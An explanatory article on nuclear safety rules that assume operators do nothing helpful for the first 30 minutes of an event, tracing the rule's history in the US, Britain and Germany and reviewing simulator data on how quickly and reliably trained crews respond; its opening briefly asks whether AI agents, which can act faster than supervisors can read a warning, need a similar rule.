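# Design rules that credit no operator action in the first minutes of nuclear and process plant events, and whether AI agents need one

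## What does it mean to give operators no credit in the first minutes?

Before a nuclear power plant may run, its designers must show that it would stay safe through a long list of faults and accidents. In many countries, they assume that the operators do nothing helpful for a set time after the event begins, often 30 minutes. Automatic equipment has to keep the plant safe on its own during that time. Engineers call this giving the operators no credit, and the interval is the no-credit period. Chemical plants and oil refineries have no single figure of this kind, but their designers also ask whether a person would have time to respond to an alarm. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using tools to do things such as run commands or change records. An agent can do irreversible damage in seconds, which may be before its supervisor has time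 to read a warning.

Crediting an action or a device means counting on it to work when showing that a design is safe. NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2023), a draft handbook for licence reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, requires applicants to list every protection function that the analysis credits, with its expected delay, and to identify every credited operator action. The plant's technical specifications must then set operating conditions for the credited equipment. A designer who gives operators no credit must show that the design is safe without relying on their actions, but this does not imply that the operators will fail.

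### One upset with nobody at the controls

One example is the loss of normal feedwater, which NRC reviewers class among the upsets likely to happen at least once in a plant's life. In a pressurised water reactor, pumps send feedwater to the steam generators, where hot coolant from the reactor boils it. If the pumps stop, the steam generators keep boiling off the water they hold, and as the level falls they remove less of the reactor's heat. When sensors detect that the water level has crossed a set limit, the protection system drops the control rods into the core. This is an automatic trip, a shutdown or other protective action that starts without a person when a measured value crosses a limit. The reference levels for existing reactors agreed by WENRA (2021), the association of Western European nuclear regulators, require at least one of a reactor's two shutdown systems to work within four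 to six seconds.

The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, so another automatic signal starts standby pumps that feed the steam generators from a reserve tank. By now real operators would be reading the alarms that fill the control room, and might well be doing something useful. In the analysis, nobody touches a control, and the calculated temperatures and pressures must still stay within their limits.

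The calculation runs until the plant reaches a safe state, in which the hazard is under control and can stay that way without quick action. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Glossary of terms* (2026) gives a fuller definition for a reactor: the chain reaction no longer sustains itself, heat removal is adequate, continuing releases of radioactivity are limited, and the safety margins are steady, growing or large enough to cover any remaining physical processes.

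The loss of feedwater is a design basis event, meaning a fault or accident that designers must show the plant can withstand under conservative assumptions. "Conservative" means that analysts choose models, data and assumptions so that the result errs on the safe side of their best estimate. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a draft of July 2026, designers may exclude faults inside the facility from the design basis if they are likely to start less than about once in 100,000 years.

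Similar rules apply to equipment. WENRA also requires analysts to assume the worst single equipment failure, to treat a control rod as stuck outside the core when analyzing accidents, and to assume that safety systems perform at the level least helpful for the event. Equipment without a safety classification counts only where it would make matters worse, so analysts can't credit a normal control system even if it would very probably save the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes in its 2019 guide to deterministic safety analysis that some countries make a harsher assumption about operators than inaction, taking an operator's error during recovery as the single failure.

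### The timeline in a UK safety case

Someone eventually has to act, if only because tanks run low. The time available for that action runs from the operator's first indication of the event until the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. The time required is how long a person needs to detect the event, diagnose it, decide what to do and complete the action. Under ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, engineers find the time available by modelling the fault and the plant's response, and the time required by analysing the task, simulating it or watching people do it.

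ONR's inspectors place both intervals on one timeline of seven points. To illustrate them, suppose that in the feedwater case the operators must start a second water supply by hand before the reserve tank runs low. The times below are invented.

| Point | What happens | Minutes after the indication |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The state of the plant calls for a safety system | −1 |
| T1 | The operator receives an indication of that demand | 0 |
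| Tp | The operators have detected and diagnosed the event and are ready to act | 12 |
| T2 | The analysis may begin to credit manual action | 30 |
| Tc | The operators have completed the action | 36 |
| T3 | Last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe | 45 |
| T4 | The plant is in a safe, quiet condition | 70 |

T2 is either Tp or 30 minutes after T1, whichever is later. Here the crew is ready after 12 minutes, but the analyst must assume that they do not act until minute 30. The action takes six minutes, so Tc is minute 36. If the diagnosis had taken 38 minutes, T2 would have been minute 38, because the 30 minutes are a minimum.

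To pass the test, the crew must complete its action (Tc) before T3. The time from T3 to T4 is reserved for the pumps, valves and cooling water to work after the crew has finished. If the crew finishes later than T3, the safety system starts too late to bring the plant to a safe condition. In the example, the crew finishes nine minutes before the deadline, so the action passes.

With a smaller reserve tank, T3 would fall at minute 33. A crew that needs 12 minutes to get ready and six to act would finish by minute 18, 15 minutes before T3, but the case would still fail because the analysis has them finishing at minute 36. For a new plant, the designer would normally enlarge the tank, which moves T3 later, or make the second supply start automatically. ONR says the purpose of the rule is to influence the size and automation of safety systems in this way, and acknowledges that the figure is not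 based on a systematic analysis of how long operators take. The rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet know what is happening.

The example has two margins. The 18 minutes between Tp and T2 are the conservatism added by the 30-minute rule, and an inspector has to judge whether that is enough to cover the uncertainty in the estimate of Tp. The nine minutes between Tc and T3 protect against slow execution. Neither margin is much use if the estimates are careless. ONR expects the estimate of Tp to include time for people to finish what they were doing, take in the alarms and make sense of the situation, and it recommends testing whether some foreseeable delay would make the whole sequence fail. It also warns inspectors that time is never the only influence on how people perform and may not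 be the largest one. For example, a misleading display can cause a crew to fail even when it has 40 minutes to act.

### The UK, European and IAEA rules

The current British rule is in two principles of ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the edition that the 2026 draft is to replace. Under ESS.8, a safety system should start automatically in fast-acting faults, typically those of less than 30 minutes, and then need no human help to do its job. ESS.9 applies where people will eventually have to support the system. The designer must show that it can run unaided for long enough, which a supporting paragraph sets at about 30 minutes. An emergency pump that starts by itself but empties its tank in ten minutes would not meet ESS.9. Inspectors apply these principles as expectations when they judge a safety case, the structured argument that a facility is safe, and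 a licensee may depart from them with good enough reasons.

The European and international rules look almost the same until one asks when the 30 minutes begin.

| Rule | Figure | Clock starts at | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, current (ONR) | About 30 minutes | Indication to the operator | Strong expectation for new plants; case by case for existing ones |
| UK, 2026 draft (ONR) | About 30 minutes | The fault | With appropriate justification |
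| Europe (WENRA) | 30 minutes | The initiating event | With justification, written procedures and regular simulator practice |
| International (IAEA) | For example, 30 minutes in the control room and 60 in the field | Not specified | Designer justifies and validates the time for the particular reactor |

For many events the difference hardly matters, as ONR points out, because the fault and the first alarm come at much the same time. It matters when the alarm comes much later than the fault. If a slow leak triggers no alarm for 20 minutes, the current British clock lets the analyst credit the operators from minute 50 after the leak begins, whereas the European clock allows it from minute 30, when the crew has known about the leak for only ten minutes. WENRA also says that control room staff must have sufficient time to understand the situation, so a regulator could still reject the ten minutes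 as too short, even though the 30-minute rule would allow it.

The British draft would change when the period without operator credit starts. Under its principle EDS.11, which merges ESS.8 and ESS.9, no human intervention should be necessary to deliver a critical safety function for about 30 minutes "from the fault". Read literally, that is the European starting point, and for a hidden fault it guarantees operators less time than the present rule does. Another part of the draft partly guards against this by letting a designer claim a human action only where people have sufficient time, adequate information for diagnosis, procedures and training. ONR (2026), in its consultation document, presented such mergers as simplification and did not list the new starting point among the changes. The practical effect will probably depend largely on how ONR rewrites its guide for inspectors. The consultation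 closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date of the final text.

The IAEA's guide offers 30 and 60 minutes only as examples of a "conservatively specified time", and the designer must justify the time chosen for the reactor in question. The 60 minutes apply to field actions, which are carried out outside the control room, such as turning a valve by hand. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, sets no fixed total for field actions. For those directed from the control room, it wants at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the work itself. If the instruction takes five minutes, the walk 15 and the valve another 15, the action is complete at minute 65, which is later than the IAEA's example. ONR cautions that 60 minutes may be too short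 even on a realistic estimate.

The rules also differ in the kinds of plant they cover. WENRA's applies only to reactors, while the British principles also cover fuel plants and other nuclear facilities. American designers use a separate industry standard for the timing of manual actions. For advanced reactors that rely on passive safety systems, driven by forces such as gravity and natural circulation, NRC reviewers must confirm that the plant can reach a safe and stable condition and hold it for at least 72 hours with no operator action and no power from outside its safety systems. Designers can therefore exceed the thirty minutes that is a common convention for plants with active pumps and valves.

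### Where the rule stops

The no-credit period is part of the conservative analysis of design basis events. Probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how often accidents would occur and what contributes most to them, needs realistic inputs, and ONR does not require analysts to assume 30 minutes of detection and planning for this kind of analysis. In the invented example, a risk analyst would assume the crew finishes at minute 18 and assign a probability that they get it wrong. The same crew can get no credit when analysts are deciding how large the tank must be, and a good chance of success when they are estimating what is likely to happen at a plant that has that tank.

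The rule also does not apply to severe accidents, such as those in which the core melts. Both ONR and the IAEA allow best-estimate assumptions about operators in these accidents, since by that stage the safety systems have failed or the event has exceeded what they could handle. ONR still asks inspectors to treat claims of early action with considerable caution, because operators know such accidents only from exercises and perhaps from simulators with limited models.

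Operators may still act in the first minutes, even though the safety analysis assumes no help from them. They may start a safety system before the automatic signal does, and may step in if it fails. The British principles forbid a design that would let operators cancel a safety system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it.

Some tasks are too simple for the 30-minute rule to make sense. ONR gives the example of a crane driver on a nuclear site. The driver is already at the controls, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop the crane. A licensee can therefore reasonably argue for crediting action the driver takes well before 30 minutes have passed. Regulators wrote the rule for crews with none of those advantages, such as a reactor crew facing an unexplained drop in pressure.

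Finally, the no-credit period applies only once, at the start of an event, when operators must notice that something is wrong and work out what. A new alarm an hour later does not start another 30 minutes, though the designer still has to show that the crew would have time to deal with it.

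## Where did the ten-minute and thirty-minute figures come from?

American designers worked for years to a "ten-minute rule", allowing ten minutes after the start of a design basis event before relying on the operator. In the late 1970s the NRC asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, what evidence could support a rule on operator timing. In *Safety Related Operator Action*, Bott and Haas described the ten-minute rule as a loose habit. They knew of no written statement of it and no basis for it, and designers frequently used other times.

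The unwritten rule had little evidence behind it. Serious accidents were too rare to provide statistics, and human response under stress is hard to measure. Most of the fast protective actions were already automatic, so analysts had concentrated on the reliability of equipment. Bott and Haas reviewed typical safety reports and found very few design basis events in which the designers relied on an operator. The rule may have had most of its effect by keeping operators out of the licensing analysis.

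### Draft N660

The American Nuclear Society, which writes design standards for the US nuclear industry, tried to turn the practice into a formal standard, known in draft as N660. The first version, in 1973, started from the ten-minute rule and covered all accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, voted against it on 26 April 1974. The commission wanted more automation and suggested very long time margins, such as one hour.

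The choice of margin determines how much equipment a plant needs. Suppose an emergency pump draws a tonne of water a minute from a tank that operators must refill. With a ten-minute margin, the tank must hold at least ten tonnes, plus whatever the pump uses while the operators refill it. With a one-hour margin, it must hold at least 60 tonnes, or the designer must make the refilling automatic. Owners of existing plants also had reason to worry, because a regulator might require them to modify designs it had already licensed.

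The chairman of the writing group largely rewrote the draft over the following winter. A committee of the society approved the fourth version in February 1975, with many negative comments, and after several more revisions the society released the standard for trial use in November 1976. The trial version sorted events into classes by frequency and severity. Between the alarm and the start of the operator's action, it allowed ten minutes for Condition II events, the mildest and most common it covered, and twenty minutes for Conditions III and IV. The designer had to add time for completing the action and for the equipment to take effect. Condition IV includes the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break drains cooling water from the reactor circuit.

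The writing group reasoned that operators need longer when an event is severe, rare or unfamiliar. During the margin, operators would recover from the initial stress, diagnose the event, plan a response and check that the automatic systems had worked. The draft set times only for correct actions and did not explicitly address the harm a wrong action might do.

The group acknowledged that the available data could not justify its values. It released them because designers needed a consistent basis and regulators were otherwise deciding the question plant by plant. After the trial, the group suggested keeping the framework but leaving the values open until research could supply them. The values that eventually followed were 5, 10 and 20 minutes, which halved the trial values for the two milder classes.

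Bott and Haas collected some early evidence by asking operators at pressurised water reactors how long they would need to get over the shock, diagnose an event and begin the immediate response. About 28 operators each picked the three events they thought would take longest. Their estimates averaged 111 seconds for those events and 35 seconds for the quickest ones. The average for a loss-of-coolant accident was only about two minutes.

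A safety rule has to allow for slow responses as well as typical ones, so a 20-minute margin is less generous than those averages make it look. Bott and Haas also asked what share of operators would have responded by various times, and fitted a curve to the answers for the slowest events. On that curve, half the operators respond within 22 seconds and 95% within about three minutes, but one in a thousand takes more than 19 minutes. The answers were guesses, and they probably underestimated how long operators take. Bott and Haas could compare them with plant records for one event, in which an emergency cooling system starts when nothing is wrong, and real operators had taken longer than the survey suggested.

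They concluded that they had too little data to judge the proposed values, although the data they had did not support margins as long as an hour. They accepted a time margin as an interim measure, but thought that designers should eventually leave to operators only the tasks that people perform more reliably than machines. They also doubted the assumption that operators always finish diagnosing before they act, since operators may do both at once in a slowly developing event.

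### Generic Issue B-17

The NRC keeps a list of generic issues, which are safety questions that affect many plants. In 1978 it added B-17, on whether to set a time criterion for operator actions and require automation where plants could not meet it. One concern was emergency cooling after a loss-of-coolant accident at some pressurised water reactors. The pumps first inject water from a storage tank. At these plants, operators had to switch the pumps by hand to recirculating water before the tank ran dry, and they had less time to do so if the break was larger.

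NRC's *Item B-17*, the official record of the issue, includes a March 1982 estimate of the benefit of adding automation. The staff measured the benefit in man-rem, a unit of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed. They estimated the total risk from American power reactors over their remaining lives at 280,000 man-rem, assumed that operator error caused 40% of it, and divided that share equally between the early response and the later recovery.

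| | Early response | Later recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from operator error (man-rem) | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Share of actions that operators perform | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those actions to automate | 50% | 20% |
| Assumed failure rate of operators | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Assumed failure rate of automatic controls | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Estimated benefit (man-rem) | 2,800 | 5,000 |

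The failure rates are assumed orders of magnitude for trained and practised operators. The gap between person and machine is widest in the early period, when a person is assumed to fail 100 times as often. But the estimated benefit of further automation is smaller in that period, because automatic systems already performed nine-tenths of the early actions.

The staff estimated that avoiding a total of 7,800 man-rem would cost $72 million. New equipment accounted for $53.7 million, at $500,000 for each older plant and $250,000 for each newer one. The newer plants would cost less because other rules already required them to automate the switch to recirculation and the start of the standby feedwater pumps. Design reviews at 143 plants added $14.3 million, and the NRC's own work added $4 million. That came to about $9,200 per man-rem avoided, and the staff gave the issue medium priority.

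The published benefit may be too low, because the calculation appears to discount it twice. The record gives only the results, but a simple multiplication reproduces them. For the early period, 56,000 man-rem times 10% times one half is 2,800. The 56,000 man-rem was already the part of the risk that came from operators' errors, so it should not have been multiplied by the 10% share of actions that operators performed. Without that step, the benefit for both periods is about 38,000 man-rem, nearly five times the published total, and the cost falls to about $1,900 per man-rem. The staff had warned of even larger errors. They thought a design-specific analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. With that much uncertainty, the calculation could justify further study but was hardly a basis for deciding whether to automate.

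The NRC paid for that study, including simulator experiments by Oak Ridge, while the American Nuclear Society kept working on its standard. According to the conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* (1991), the standard's 1984 edition contained simple timing requirements for preliminary design. The society's working group was checking whether newer industry data validated them, and the NRC hoped to use the revised edition to resolve its own issue.

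The revision appeared in 1994, and the NRC staff proposed to close B-17 by endorsing it in a regulatory guide. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a body of experts that advises the NRC, opposed this in a letter of 14 November 1995. It found "no technical basis" for the standard's minimum times. The staff had compared the times with results from simulator exercises, but the ACRS did not accept that this showed the times were suitably conservative. It also pointed out that the standard did not cover advanced reactors.

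The staff agreed to look for alternatives to a time criterion, and in March 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements. It based this decision on changes it had required since the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators now trained on simulators of their own plants and followed emergency procedures that let them respond to symptoms without first identifying the accident, and every operating plant had completed a study of its own risks. The staff argued that, with these changes in place, requiring more automation would not be cost-effective or add much safety.

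ACRS agreed with the staff in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), a letter written just before the closure. The committee described its earlier objection more mildly, as a complaint that the technical basis had not been available for review. It understood that the staff might still endorse the 1994 standard for plant owners who sought permission to rely on manual action instead of automatic equipment. Its new concern was that the minimum times could then help to justify less automation, so it asked to see the staff's evaluation before any endorsement.

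### Thirty minutes in Britain and Germany

While the American committees argued over 10 and 20 minutes, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which then housed the nuclear inspectorate, published *Safety assessment principles for nuclear power reactors* (1979). Principle 124 called for automatic protection, with no operator action necessary "in a timescale of approximately 30 minutes". Like the current principles, it also barred designs that would let operators cancel a correct protective action.

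Principle 124 set the same time for every fault that needed the protection system, unlike the American draft, which used a sliding scale. It did not specify whether the time ran from the fault or from the alarm, which later British guidance had to settle. HSE did not explain how it derived the figure. Inspectors were to use the principles as a framework for judgement, and most of the principles applied only as far as was reasonably practicable.

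The principles were then revised several times. HSE amended them in 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station found that they differed from the state-owned electricity company's design criteria. The 2014 edition still included the 30-minute figure.

German regulators addressed operator action at two levels of rules. The first was the interior ministry's (BMI) *Bekanntmachung von Sicherheitskriterien für Kernkraftwerke* (1977), a set of safety criteria for nuclear power plants. Criterion 6.1 required a reliable protection system that acted when measurements reached set values, and it barred designs in which manual commands could impair or prevent a necessary protective action. It set no period during which the plant had to manage without operator action.

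The 30-minute figure appeared in a more detailed technical rule, KTA's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), from Germany's nuclear safety standards committee. Designers had to arrange the safety system so that no manual protective action would be needed in the first 30 minutes of an accident. The rule permitted justified exceptions for very rare events, such as an external impact on the plant during refuelling. For the manual actions that remained, it defined a special class of alarm that obliged staff to start a protective action within a set period. KTA confirmed the text unchanged in 1990, 1995 and 2000. The clause that set the 30 minutes gave no reason for the number.

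Britain and Germany combined the waiting period with a ban on blocking the automatic systems. This suggests that their regulators worried about wrong actions as well as slow ones, whereas the American draft dealt mainly with whether a correct action would come in time. It is unclear why both countries chose 30 minutes rather than 20 or 40, and the published rules do not show whether either took the figure from the other.

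The 2014 principles, as ONR quotes them, justify the 30 minutes on different grounds, as "internationally accepted relevant good practice for power reactors". That practice includes the WENRA reference levels and the IAEA's example, which give the same number. The agreement probably shows that designers can meet the rule at an acceptable cost. It is not an independent measurement of how long operators need, because countries that had used 30 minutes for decades helped to write the international texts.

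ONR treats the figure as a design principle for sizing automatic systems, and does not claim that it came from a systematic analysis of operators' needs. ONR adds that such an analysis could not have produced a general figure, because its result would hold only for a particular event and would change with the plant's design, how its owner runs it and the support its operators get.

Another reason to keep the figure separate from measured performance is that a company with a very quick crew could otherwise build a smaller tank. The plant would then depend on having a crew that quick for the rest of its life, through changes of staff and lapses in training. The British rule prevents this at a new plant unless the designer can justify an exception.

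### Can a convention be a good rule?

A fixed number is most useful at the start of a project, when designers must choose tank sizes and the number of automatic functions but don't yet have a finished control room, written procedures or a trained crew to time. ONR accepts conservative assumptions at that stage, provided that designers test them as the design matures. A minimum set by the regulator is also harder to reduce than a calculated time. An analyst who needs an answer of 18 minutes may be able to find reasons to shorten a calculated 22.

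The number still needs to be roughly right. A margin of one minute would leave almost no allowance for a slow diagnosis, and one of several hours could force designers to add equipment that brings little benefit and needs maintenance. Despite its weaknesses, the Oak Ridge survey suggests that a margin of tens of minutes would cover all but very slow responses. Its data can't be used to choose between 20 minutes and 30, and they don't show whether the responses would be correct.

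How a rule uses its number matters more than where the number came from. Draft N660 accepted any operator action that passed the time tests, so its minimum margin served as a prediction of when a crew would be ready. If that margin was too short, a design could pass even though its crew might not act in time. ACRS was right to demand evidence for numbers used in this way. The British test uses 30 minutes or the crew's estimated preparation time, whichever is longer. Thirty minutes may be a poor estimate of what a crew needs, but it cannot reduce the time allowed for a slow crew. At worst, it makes the designer provide more capacity or automation than necessary.

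This defence fails if people treat 30 minutes as proof that operators have enough time. To prevent this, ONR also requires evidence that the crew can diagnose the event and complete the action.

The American standard has since moved towards evidence of that kind. Its 2019 edition, ANSI/ANS-58.8-2019, which the American Nuclear Society reaffirmed in 2024, sets methods for calculating the time that a manual action needs and for validating the result. This partly answers the 1995 objection, because the designer has to support the time for each action with an analysis that others can check. Early in a project, however, the inputs are estimates, and if they prove optimistic after construction, a larger tank is expensive to add. For a new plant it makes sense to use both approaches. The fixed minimum sets the initial size of the tank, and the later calculation, tested with real crews, can identify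 actions that need more than 30 minutes.

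## How fast and how reliably do trained operators respond?

Bott and Haas recommended gathering the missing data on response times by timing licensed operators in training simulators, which reproduce a control room and calculate how the plant would react to each action. They also planned to time operators at working plants during the same kinds of event, so that analysts could correct the simulator results for any difference.

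*Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) reported the programme's first simulator results for boiling water reactors, in which the cooling water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine directly. These results preceded the comparison with plant records, so they describe only how crews performed in a simulator.

### Ten malfunctions in a simulator

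Twenty-four teams from three electricity companies took part during their regular refresher training. Most teams had four members, although two or three people usually ran a single reactor. Instructors introduced ten malfunctions without telling the teams what to expect, and a computer checked the position of every switch four times a second. The simulator copied the control room of one company's plant, and half the teams came from that plant. Teams from the other two companies were not consistently slower.

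The response time ran from the first sign of trouble, usually an alarm, to the first significant action that the written procedures called for. Observers also tried to record when each team recognised the malfunction, but gave up because several operators were acting at once in the first moments. The times therefore include noticing the problem, diagnosing it and starting to respond.

The table compares the results with the margins in N660, the draft American standard. A few very slow teams raise the geometric mean less than they would an ordinary average. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of teams would act, according to a curve Beare and colleagues fitted to the results.

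| Malfunction | Class in the draft | Geometric mean (seconds) | 95th percentile (seconds) | Draft margin (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater flow controller failure | II | 12 | 69 | 300 |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | II | 7 | 57 | 300 |
| Feedwater pump trip | II | 10 | 55 | 300 |
| Turbine trip | II | 17 | 54 | 300 |
| Condenser tube leak | II | 75 | 322 | 300 |
| High radioactivity in cooling water | II | 112 | 297 | 300 |
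| Loss of condenser vacuum | II | 185 | 387 | 300 |
| Loss of off-site power | III | 12 | 55 | 600 |
| Steam relief valve stuck open | III | 89 | 350 | 600 |
| Fuel damage | IV | 7 | 22 | 1,200 |

Response times for two of the seven Condition II events, the mildest class, exceeded the draft's five minutes, and a third came within three seconds of it. The 387 seconds for the loss of condenser vacuum is hard to interpret because the clock started at the first sign of the event, when the generator's output began to fall slowly on a digital meter. All but one of the teams acted before any alarm sounded, so some of that time probably passed before anyone had noticed a problem. In the condenser tube leak, operators had to check several instruments to find out which condenser was leaking.

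The draft gave operators more time for more severe events, but the teams responded fastest to fuel damage, the only event in the most severe class. Beare and colleagues thought the times depended more on how clear the alarms were and how simple the response was than on how severe the event was. Fuel damage set off unmistakable alarms and tripped the reactor, and the operators knew what to do after a trip. When the relief valve stuck open, someone had to leave the main control board and read a temperature recorder on a back panel. The results did not support the draft's sliding scale, but three events are too few to settle how people respond to severe accidents, especially in a simulator where nobody is in danger.

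A quick first action did not always solve the problem. When the feedwater controller failed, one team switched to manual control within four seconds and kept the reactor's water level steady. Eight other teams did not regain control in time, and the reactor tripped automatically because the water level was too high. One of those teams has a recorded response time of 23 seconds, but that was for turning a switch after the trip.

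### Why designers look at the slowest crews

The stuck relief valve shows how widely response times vary. The valve lets steam from the reactor into a large pool of water, which heats up. Operators should find out which of 13 valves is open and try to close it from the control board. If the pool reaches 95°F (35°C), they must start cooling it, and at 110°F (43°C) they must trip the reactor by hand.

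The study gives response times for 18 teams in this event, ranging from 14 to 262 seconds. The ordinary average is 111 seconds, well above the geometric mean of 89, because a few slow teams raise it. Response times are often skewed this way, since a crew can't act much faster than the quickest one but can easily take several minutes longer.

Response times are log-normal when their logarithms form a bell curve. Slow and fast crews then differ from the median by a ratio rather than by a fixed number of seconds. On the fitted curve, half of the crews act within 89 seconds, a quarter within 51 seconds (89 divided by about 1.75) and three-quarters within 156 seconds (89 multiplied by about 1.75). The times for all ten malfunctions fitted this pattern reasonably well.

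If a designer allowed 89 seconds for this action, about half of all crews would be too late. The group that wrote the draft standard recommended using the 95th percentile instead, and Beare and colleagues agreed. Even then, one crew in 20 would miss the deadline. The fitted 95th percentile of 350 seconds is also uncertain, because it is longer than any of the 18 teams took. With so few teams, estimates for the slowest crews depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

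### From response times to the chance of a missed diagnosis

Analysts who estimate the risk from a whole plant use time-reliability curves to judge how likely a crew is to miss a deadline. These curves give the chance that a crew has still not diagnosed an event after a certain time. The relief valve results can serve as a simple example if the first correct action counts as evidence of a diagnosis. The following values come from extending the fitted curve.

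| Time since the alarm | Chance that the crew has not yet acted |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 68% |
| 2 minutes | 36% |
| 5 minutes | 7% |
| 10 minutes | 1% |
| 20 minutes | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 30 minutes | about 1 in 6,500 |

Only the first few rows have much evidence behind them, since every team had acted within five minutes. The bottom row depends heavily on how one fits the curve. Using the ordinary standard deviation of the logarithms of the same 18 times lowers the chance at 30 minutes from 1 in 6,500 to about 1 in 24,000. Any estimate of a rare failure from a small experiment has this problem.

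The best-known time-reliability curve comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a 1983 method that Guttmann and Swain described in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The curve was based on expert judgement, not measured diagnoses. According to a 2020 presentation by the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes, THERP's creators acknowledged that the curve was "wildly speculative". The consultancy had a better opinion of the parts of THERP for carrying out an action once the crew has decided on it.

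*A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability* (Jung, Kim and Park, 2024) notes that analysts still use the curve widely, and proposes a replacement for control rooms with modern displays and controls. Even an updated curve is difficult to apply to many different events. In the 1982 experiments, the typical response time was about 27 times as long for the loss of condenser vacuum as for fuel damage. A single curve could overestimate the response time for one event and underestimate it for the other.

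One newer method separates running out of time from other kinds of failure. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)*, described a method that the NRC developed with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry. It calculates the probability of human error (HEP) as

HEP = Pt + Pc

Pt is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available, even if the crew follows its procedures correctly. Pc is the chance that the crew fails in another way, such as dismissing important data, misreading a procedure or choosing the wrong strategy.

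To find Pt, analysts estimate a range for the time available and the time operators need. For example, suppose a pressurised water reactor has lost all feedwater, and operators must cool it by injecting water into the reactor circuit and releasing hot coolant. Xing and colleagues give the operators about 90 minutes before the steam generators boil dry if the plant has run at full power for 18 months, and about two hours if it has run at full power for one month. Assume these two cases are equally likely, nine crews in ten finish within 80 minutes, and the tenth takes 100 minutes. The slow crew fails only in the 90-minute case, so Pt is 10% times one half, or 5%. If Pc is 2%, the total probability of failure is about 7%.

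Many analysts would use 90 minutes in both cases, which raises Pt to 10%. EPRI saw some merit in the newer approach but wanted more research before analysts adopted it widely. It argued that using the shortest available time already allows for variation between plant conditions. Using the shortest time is easier to defend when data are scarce, but it can exaggerate the risk when the worst conditions are uncommon.

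The time required is often harder to estimate than the time available, because analysts depend on simulator sessions and interviews. Xing and colleagues warn that people's estimates tend to stay close to times they have already seen and to overlook complications. Interruptions can make a task take 30% to 100% longer, not counting the interruption itself. Xing and colleagues therefore advise analysts to ask several trainers or operators and to find out how long the slowest crews would need.

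They also say that analysts may usually ignore Pt for control room actions that follow written procedures if the time available is at least twice the average time required. Xing and colleagues caution that this may be too small a margin for short actions. The relief valve times support this concern, since two of the 18 teams took more than twice the average of 111 seconds.

The evidence for these estimates is still growing. The NRC's IDHEAS-DATA collection includes two tables on the uncertainty in how long tasks take. The NRC described them as a small portion of what it had collected, and it had begun to analyse more of the literature to write guidance on the subject.

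### Why allow 30 minutes if crews act within two?

In the 1982 experiments, the typical team acted within two minutes in nine of the ten events, whereas British designers must assume 30 minutes of inaction. The figures differ partly because the experiments measured only the time to the first correct action. On the British timeline, manual action begins at that point, and the crew may still have a lot to do. In the relief valve event, for example, a crew could act within a minute and still have to cool the pool and trip the reactor later.

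The experiments also favoured quick responses. Beare and colleagues chose events where they could easily identify the correct actions and that happened often enough at real plants to provide data for comparison. Operators had to memorise the opening steps of their emergency procedures, and in the fastest events they probably had no time to look anything up. The results therefore show how quickly operators start a practised response, but show less about how quickly they respond to an unfamiliar combination of faults.

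Operators in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong. When the feedwater controller failed, eight teams responded before the alarm sounded about eight seconds later. Beare and colleagues attributed this to the teams' alertness and expected fewer such responses at a working plant. Critics of simulator research add that real operators may be surprised or frightened, and may hesitate to take a costly action while the situation is unclear. This could affect response times greatly, but the 1982 results can't show by how much.

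Team size probably helped too, because the computer recorded the first correct action by anyone in the team. If each person has an even chance of being faster than average, there is a 94% chance that at least one member of a team of four is faster, compared with 75% for a team of two. A smaller crew on a real shift would therefore take longer, on average, to make its first correct action.

The time to allow for a response also depends on how strict the safety target is. In Issue B-17, the NRC staff assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands. If a designer wanted the chance that a crew had done nothing to be equally low, extending the fitted curves would give a wait of about a minute and a half for fuel damage, 33 minutes for the stuck relief valve and 34 minutes for the condenser tube leak, the longest of the ten. These figures go far beyond what data from two dozen teams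 can establish, and regulators did not derive their rule this way. Still, they show that a typical response of one or two minutes is compatible with a safety margin of half an hour.

The same calculation suggests that 30 minutes is much longer than necessary when the alarm is clear and the response is simple, as for the crane driver. The experiments give no good reason to shorten the period for confusing events.

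### Mistakes that response times leave out

Beare and colleagues found that teams failed to operate a control in 33 of the 614 cases (5.4%) where their written procedures specifically required it. The rate was 3.1% for teams from the company whose control room the simulator copied and 10.4% for teams from another company. The third company's teams missed none, but there were only three such teams.

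The overall rate of 5.4% was more than ten times the general figure of about 0.3% in an earlier edition of the handbook by Guttmann and Swain. However, the handbook's figure covered all kinds of tasks, while the teams were responding to emergencies. The rate also does not mean that 5.4% of emergency responses would fail, because some of the missed operations were minor housekeeping, and the researchers counted four errors if a team skipped one step that involved four switches.

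Faster teams did not make more errors. Five of the six quickest teams made no detected omissions, although the overall relationship between a team's speed and its error rate was not statistically significant. But operators tended to make more omissions in the events they responded to fastest. Beare and colleagues suggested that operators might have relied on memory in those events and checked their procedures in the slower ones. This is a guess, because they had usable error data for only eight events and did not record when anyone consulted a procedure.

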